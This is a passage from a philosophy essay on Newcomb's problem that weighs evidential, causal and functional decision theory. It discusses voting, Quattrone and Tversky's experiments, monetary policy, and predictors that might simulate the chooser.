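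According to the notes, the analogy fails when you act against your own inclination. If you prefer one route but take another, you have no reason to expect your colleague to switch as well. And if you would rather stay at home, forcing yourself to vote doesn't show that others will do the same. This is the tickle defence again, with reluctance to vote in place of a craving for cigarettes. The objection holds for someone who votes on a private whim. But other supporters are probably reluctant too, and are weighing the same reasons to vote anyway. If those reasons persuade you, that is some evidence that they will persuade others, as in Ahmed's reply about shared deliberation.

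Knowledge of past elections may weaken the evidence further. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky points out that by election day you have usually seen how many people like you voted before. He compares this to seeing into the box before you choose, and he expects it to screen off much of what your own vote would indicate. The referendum calculation supports him if the records show a clear majority. Otherwise it supports him less, partly because turnout varies between elections, so a million votes from four years ago are weaker evidence about today's q than a million fresh ones.

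Yudkowsky favours *logical decision theory*, on which you should choose as if you were deciding the output of every decision process sufficiently similar to yours. You therefore compare the total time and effort that voting would take everyone who reasons as you do with what their votes would achieve together. He admits that nobody has settled how similar two processes have to be. If only people who have heard of logical decision theory count, the group may be too small for voting to be worth the effort.

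### Quattrone and Tversky's experiments

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people vote for evidential reasons by varying what a vote would indicate while keeping its causal effect the same. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the winning margin in an election.

According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a fictional country with two parties. Each party had 4 million supporters, and there were 4 million independents. In one version, analysts agreed that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and that the independents would decide the election. In the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party that brought more of its supporters to the polls would win.

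In both versions, a student's vote could suggest high turnout among Party A's supporters. But in the first version it would suggest equally high turnout for the other party, so it was good news about the result only in the second. A single vote was equally likely to be decisive in both versions. More students said they would vote in the second version, as Quattrone and Tversky had predicted.

A purely causal reasoner who understood the set-up would not have responded to the difference, so the result is evidence against the view that everyone reasons causally about voting. But it doesn't show that the students followed EDT. According to Wikisum, those in the second version were also more likely to think that their decision would *affect* other supporters. A student with that belief is reasoning causally from a false premise, as some one-boxers may be. The second version could also have appealed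 to loyalty, since staying at home feels more like letting your side down when the result depends on your side's turnout. A simpler criticism, also in the notes, is that people may not act in a real election as they say they would in a questionnaire.

In the other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then repeat the test. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others learned that they tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had learned was a sign of long life. The supposed cause was a type of heart, which nobody can change by keeping an arm in cold water for more or less time. The smoking lesion has the same structure, and the students acted as though producing the right symptom could improve their prospects.

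Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people can deceive themselves in this way when a situation is imprecise enough for them to regard something they are doing on purpose as something they merely observe. They tested the idea in four dot-tracking experiments. It fits the cold-water case well, because it is hard to tell whether you are enduring more pain or feeling less of it. It fits voting less well, because it is much clearer to you that you chose to go to the polling station. If people treat their votes as signs, some other process is probably responsible, perhaps loyalty or false causal beliefs.

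### A voter whose conscientiousness is bad news

In the usual examples, evidential reasoning and civic duty both favour voting. Neal separates them with an election between a liberal and a conservative. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal, and conscientious people the conservative. You are tolerant and conscientious, and you support the liberal. You know that conscientious people have their own way of deciding whether to vote, so your decision is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will.

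As an invented example, suppose you support the liberal, as do 300,000 of a million conscientious voters, while the other 700,000 support the conservative. If deciding to vote raises your estimate of their turnout by one percentage point, you should expect 3,000 more liberal votes and 7,000 more conservative ones. Your vote adds one to the liberal's total, but your decision is evidence that the liberal is probably about 4,000 votes further behind. EDT therefore recommends staying at home, even if voting is no burden to you.

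CDT will probably also tell a selfish voter to stay at home, but only because voting takes time and has almost no effect. If voting were easy enough, CDT would recommend it. EDT tells the voter to stay at home to avoid finding out that their opponents are conscientious. Neal finds this reason bizarre, and many readers will agree.

A defender of EDT could object that your decision should tell you more about conscientious liberals than about conscientious conservatives, because you share more with the liberals, including an interest in the same result. In the example, voting is good news if it raises your estimate of turnout among conscientious liberals by more than 7/3 as much as it raises your estimate among conscientious conservatives. That may well be true of many real voters. But the problem remains, because Neal can stipulate that your decision is equally informative about both groups,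 and such a case is possible.

The tickle defence helps less here than it might seem to. You already know that you are conscientious, so your vote gives you no new evidence of that. But you don't know how conscientious people will decide in this election, and your own decision is still evidence about that.

A defender of EDT can also accept the advice. Someone who thinks that Susan should abstain when the lesion affects her decision rule already accepts that an act can be worth avoiding because of what it indicates, so this voter's case adds no new principle. But the defender can then no longer use the appeal of voting as support for EDT without explaining why our intuitions are reliable about the ordinary voter but not about this one.

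### Whether the appeal is moral

Neal's argument depends on our finding two-boxing natural in the impersonal problem. Voting seems to count against him, because the referendum has almost the same structure and many people think you should vote. *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, an online essay, starts with Newcomb's problem and then turns to voting. It explains EDT as the advice to act as successful people characteristically do. Someone who finds that persuasive about voting could just as well take one box.

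But it fails as advice about a single referendum, because supporters who stay at home get the same result without the trouble of voting. The one-boxers' appeal to their winnings fails in the same way in a single impersonal problem.

Neal would explain the appeal of voting and cooperating as moral, and the payoffs make this plausible. When Alice cooperates, she gives Sue $1 million at a cost of $1,000 to herself. If she cares about Sue's money more than a thousandth as much as her own, CDT recommends cooperating. Hardly anyone can imagine caring less than that about an accomplice, so readers may approve of cooperation without considering what it indicates. Altruistic voters are in a similar position. But one-boxing benefits nobody except possibly the one-boxer, so if voting and cooperating appeal to us because we care about other people, their appeal gives us no reason to take one box.

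The case of the conscientious liberal supports this explanation. If people approve of voting because of what it indicates, they should approve of it less when it indicates a defeat, but if they approve of it as a duty, what it indicates shouldn't matter. Most people would probably say that the liberal should still vote, or at least that the opponents' turnout is no reason not to. Nobody seems to have asked them, but it would be easy to adapt Quattrone and Tversky's questionnaire to do so.

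Moral concern can't fully explain cooperation, however. In Shafir and Tversky's experiments, players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew the other had cooperated or knew the other had defected. Someone who cares about the other player has the same reason to cooperate in all three conditions. Something else must be influencing at least some of the players, whether evidential reasoning or quasi-magical thinking.

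People also ask, "What if everyone stayed at home?" You can ask this without appealing to concern for others, and even if you are sure that your decision tells you nothing about theirs. Many people mean it as a moral question, but Yudkowsky treats the underlying thought as part of rational choice. A one-boxer who agrees with him could accept that the conscientious liberal should vote, reject EDT for that reason, and still take one box. Neal's example therefore counts against evidential one-boxing more than against one-boxing in general.

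### When a population predicts one agent

In the referendum and the impersonal problem, the prize depends on a fact about a population, and your act is one sign of that fact. In some real choices, many people instead try to predict what a single agent will do. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, held that the theory of rational expectations is a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. On this theory, people use all the information they have to anticipate things like government policy, so a government can't count on surprising them.

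In the usual example, a government decides whether to expand the money supply after the public has formed its expectations and set wages and prices based on them.

| | Public expected steady money | Public expected expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps money steady | Stable prices, normal employment | Recession |
| Government expands | More jobs for a time | Inflation and no extra jobs |

Suppose the government prefers extra jobs to stable prices, and inflation to a recession. Expanding is better whatever the public predicts, just as taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has predicted. But if the public predicts well, a government that expands will usually get inflation, and one that holds steady will usually get stable prices.

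Here the prediction is about the government itself. People study its past decisions, its promises and the pressures on it, so the case is much closer to the standard problem than to the impersonal one. Two-boxing in Toronto therefore doesn't commit anyone to expanding the money supply. A real government also has a causal reason for restraint that a Newcomb player lacks, because what it does this year affects what people expect next year.

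The two kinds of case also differ in what an agent can gain by committing to a choice in advance. *Newcomb’s problem is just a standard time consistency problem* compares Newcomb's problem with monetary policy and argues that the answer depends on when you ask. Before the prediction is made, you would want to bind yourself to taking one box, but once it is fixed, you would want to take both. A government can benefit from binding itself, for instance by handing control of the money supply to an independent central bank, because the public will notice and adjust its expectations. A participant in the impersonal problem gains nothing by doing so, because the predictor bases its estimate on other people.

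## When the prediction is almost certain to be right

Nozick thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, so he wouldn't have expected anyone to one-box because of a statistic about Toronto. If he was right, someone can two-box in the impersonal problem and against a predictor that sorts people into categories, and still one-box against a predictor that hardly ever errs.

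Neal replies that many people already find 90% high enough to justify one-boxing, and that Ahmed and Price's argument from average returns, which assumes 95%, works equally well at 51%. But one-boxing may seem intuitively right only when the prediction is nearly certain to be correct. At R = 0.77, a two-boxer has a 23% chance of leaving with $1,001,000, but at R = 0.9999 that chance is only 0.01%, and the choice feels like one between $1 million and $1,000.

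Neither theory explains why someone would switch to one-boxing somewhere between 0.77 and 0.9999, since EDT recommends one-boxing at both figures and CDT at neither. Neal explains the switch by arguing that a predictor can't reach 0.9999 just by doing more of what gets it to 0.77. It would need a different method, and with that method CDT recommends one-boxing too.

### Whether near-certainty requires simulation

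A predictor that uses categories can improve by measuring more attributes, but eventually each participant's combination of attributes is unique, and no earlier participant is similar enough to base a prediction on. The predictor then has to know how a brain with those features would deliberate. Even that may not be enough, because someone's choice could depend on whether they happen to recall an old memory or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy like 0.9999 requires a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts and the room they are in.

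His claim depends on how variable people are. Suppose that a share v of participants waver so much that, without a simulation, their choices are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Even if the predictor is right about everyone else, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − v/2. An accuracy of 0.9999 is then possible only if at most one participant in 5,000 wavers this much, while 0.99 allows one in 50. Neal's argument is therefore convincing for 0.9999 and much less so for 0.99, the figure in many versions of the story.

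A predictor could also be almost always right without simulating anyone if groups were nearly unanimous. Imagine two towns of equal size, with 99.99% of people one-boxing in the first and 99.99% two-boxing in the second. A predictor using only your address would be right about 99.99% of one-boxers and 99.99% of two-boxers. But this case would probably fail the belief condition, because residents would probably know what made their town so uniform, such as a shared religious teaching, and could then work out what was in the box before choosing. A hidden cause, such as a gene, would avoid this problem, but it is hard to believe that a gene could settle a deliberate choice so reliably.

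Predicting a conclusion also doesn't always require reproducing the thoughts that lead to it. A chess player can be almost sure that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen without simulating the grandmaster's mind. Choices in Newcomb's problem are harder to predict because careful people disagree about it, but a predictor that understood how someone reasons might still foresee their choice from a fairly simple model. Neal concedes that some predictions too accurate to count as category prediction may not involve a conscious simulation, and says we understand consciousness too poorly to tell.

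Simulation may not achieve near-certainty either. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, so the simulation would have to use a coarser copy. Neal guesses that such a copy would be enough to create a conscious being much like the participant, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently. An artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer could be copied exactly, but Neal regards its choice as a separate problem.

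### If you might be the simulation

Suppose the predictor can run an accurate simulation of you and fills the box according to what the simulation chooses. If the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation, then you can't tell whether you are the person who will take the boxes home or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box.

Neal assumes that you want the real participant to do well, whichever you are. The real participant's winnings are then:

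| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real participant will take one box | You are simulated, and the real participant will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

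Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if you are real, but if you are simulated, one-boxing *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If each possibility has a probability of one half, CDT's comparison is:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R, or about $998,900 when R is 0.9999. This is roughly double CDT's margin because EDT also treats your choice as evidence that your counterpart will one-box, while CDT counts only what your choice causes.

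Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed this idea in a 2005 blog post, as did Neal in a 2006 paper on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you should infer from being the observer you are. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) credit both in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* and also arrive at $499,500. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed prediction by replica without noticing that you might be the replica.

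### What happens without each assumption

The argument depends on *functionalism*, the view that having a mind comes from how a system works, not from what it is made of. Without functionalism, the simulation might be a "zombie" that processes the same information but experiences nothing. If it were, you would know you were the real participant because you have experiences, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal would treat this case like category prediction, though he doesn't argue for this. A nearly infallible predictor would then be possible in principle, and EDT and CDT would conflict in exactly the situation that troubled Nozick.

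You would have to be very confident that functionalism is false for this to happen, however. With credence s that you are the simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, which gives s > 1/1,001

If you think functionalism has only a 1% chance of being true, and that you would have an even chance of being the simulation if it were, then s is 0.005, which is five times what CDT requires.

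The same inequality shows that the odds don't have to be even. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates you on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Because tails creates an extra observer, some philosophers would put your chance of being the simulation at 1/4 and others at 1/3. CDT favours one-boxing by about $249,000 on the first view and $333,000 on the second. But if you can tell which you are, perhaps from a glitch in the scenery, CDT recommends one box to the simulation and two to the real participant. The predictor would then be wrong about anyone who followed that advice.

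Suppose the predictor runs three simulations instead of one and goes by the majority. If you are sure that the other two will one-box, your choice makes no difference to the prediction even if you are simulated, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. In Neal's solution, you and the simulations all randomise, each taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The expected winnings are only eight cents more than the $1 million from always one-boxing, but the gain refutes the idea that you and your simulations are a single chooser who must always act alike.

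The assumption about concern for the real participant is more questionable. A simulation that the predictor will switch off after its choice can't spend the money. If it cares only about itself, the result doesn't matter to it, so you should choose as though you were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as usual. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone who shares nearly all your thoughts and whom you may turn out to be. He doubts that such indifference is even coherent, since you also change from minute to minute and still care about your future self.

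If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, a simulated you need only value the real participant's money more than a thousandth as much as a real you would value your own for CDT to recommend one-boxing. But Newcomb's problem stipulates that participants don't care what anyone else receives, and Neal assumes the same of Alice and Sue in the prisoner's dilemma. He can apply this assumption consistently only if the real participant counts as *you* in a way that Sue doesn't count as Alice. That is a substantial claim about personal identity, and a causal decision theorist who rejects it has no reason to one-box.

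Neal also admits that the simulation scenario may break the rules of the problem, because a participant who could be simulated doesn't know that the box is already full or empty. He says a nearly infallible predictor is impossible if we enforce the rules, and CDT recommends one-boxing if we relax them. Either way, the appeal of one-boxing at very high accuracy doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

This argument works only if simulation is the only way to reach near-certainty, which is doubtful at 0.99. It also supports one-boxing for a reason that few one-boxers have. Someone who one-boxes because the predictor is always right probably isn't wondering whether they are in a computer, and would presumably still one-box if they learned that the predictor had used a simple, unconscious model. Neal can call that intuition a mistake, but the simulation argument doesn't show that it is one.

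### Functional decision theory and group statistics

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing against an accurate predictor, whether or not the predictor's model is conscious. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute. An agent following FDT chooses the output with the best overall results, as in Yudkowsky's argument about voting.

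Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but you can't coherently imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer while the other stays the same. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If a predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, its prediction and your choice depend in this way on the same function. An error-prone model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. A lesion doesn't compute anything about you, so they regard its correlation with smoking as merely statistical. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper argued no rational person could consistently choose.

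Yudkowsky and Soares state Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has been right 99% of the time, and then explain that she builds an accurate model of the agent. The impersonal predictor has no such model, and neither does one that looks up your height and birthplace in a table. Neal presses FDT with a dilemma about these predictors:

- If FDT recommends two-boxing, its followers end up as poor as followers of CDT, and its defenders can no longer say that it succeeds where CDT fails.
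- If FDT recommends one-boxing, you have to suppose that, had your function given a different output, people in the past would have chosen differently too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

The first option fits the theory better. Yudkowsky and Soares support their distinction between predictors and lesions by asking what a follower of CDT would commit to in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but she wouldn't commit to not smoking, because that can't affect the lesion. Committing to one-box before an impersonal prediction is equally useless. They also argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone can get the million by being a predictable one-boxer. This isn't true when the predictor uses categories, since a predictable one-boxer in a category of two-boxers will probably find the box empty.

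A defender of FDT can therefore accept two-boxing here and agree with causalists that one-boxers win more because of the categories they belong to. But then high average winnings count in a theory's favour only where a different output would have led to a different prediction. This is a concession, since Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though winnings were enough. FDT still keeps its advantage against predictors that model the chooser.

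The second option isn't always extravagant, because some people in the predictor's sample may reason exactly as you do. At R = 0.8, the majority is 30 percentage points above one half, so if we ignore any effect on the announced R, a different output could change what is in the box only if more than 30% of the population shared your function. At R = 0.51, just over 1% would be enough. FDT might then recommend one-boxing at 0.51 and two-boxing at 0.8, the reverse of what we would expect from Nozick. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents form voting coalitions for the same reason, but it is unclear how similar the voters' reasoning must be, and that doubt applies here too.

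Neal argues that FDT is unnecessary even in the cases that seem to support it most, because an accurate simulation would be conscious and CDT would then recommend one-boxing too. But the two theories still give different recommendations if the simulation cares only about itself, or if a model is accurate without being conscious. If the chess example is representative, there could be many accurate models that aren't conscious.

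### One choice for every predictor

Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor uses statistics and one when it simulates you. Many people think the answer should be the same in both cases. Defenders of EDT can decide what to do without a theory of consciousness, and so can Lewis, who would two-box against any replica. Each side gives the same answer to the impersonal problem as to a problem with a nearly perfect predictor, and to them Neal's two different answers seem to suggest that he is no longer addressing the original question.

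He can answer that whether to take one box or both depends on how the prediction is made rather than how accurate it is. In the two nearly unanimous towns, R is 0.9999 and CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because asking for your address doesn't create a copy of you. Neal also mentions an accurate simulation whose results a careless assistant sometimes mixes up when filling the boxes. If these errors reduce R to 0.7, one-boxing as the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, which is worth $400,000. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, CDT favours one-boxing by $199,500.

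Another argument for a single answer concerns what sort of person to be. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught followed EDT. They reasoned that a commitment to one-boxing makes a full box likely, and many of them agreed that this also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that we should all commit to one-boxing in advance, even if we never expect to face the problem. Someone so committed would one-box in Toronto too, and so would reject the impersonal step of Neal's argument, however clear its causal structure was.

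Schwarz objects that no disposition is best in every situation. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts the million in the opaque box only if you would have taken both. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, but those disposed to one-box leave with $1,000 and those disposed to two-box leave with $1,001,000. A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That may justify being trustworthy, but it doesn't justify one-boxing when nobody has judged you. A person who knows how the predictor works can also choose to one-box only against predictors that model them. Against the others, they lose nothing by taking both boxes and gain $1,000 each time.

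That policy requires knowing the method, and Neal sets aside the case in which you merely suspect that the predictor uses simulation. On his own assumptions, even a slight suspicion can change what CDT recommends. If you give simulation a probability of u, and would have an even chance of being the simulated person, CDT recommends one-boxing when u/2 exceeds 1/1,001, which means when u is above about 0.2%. Participants in Toronto know that the predictor only counted other people's choices, so they can take both boxes without worrying about this. It is much harder to be 99.8% sure that a predictor isn't simulating you if all you know about it is that it has been right 99% of the time.
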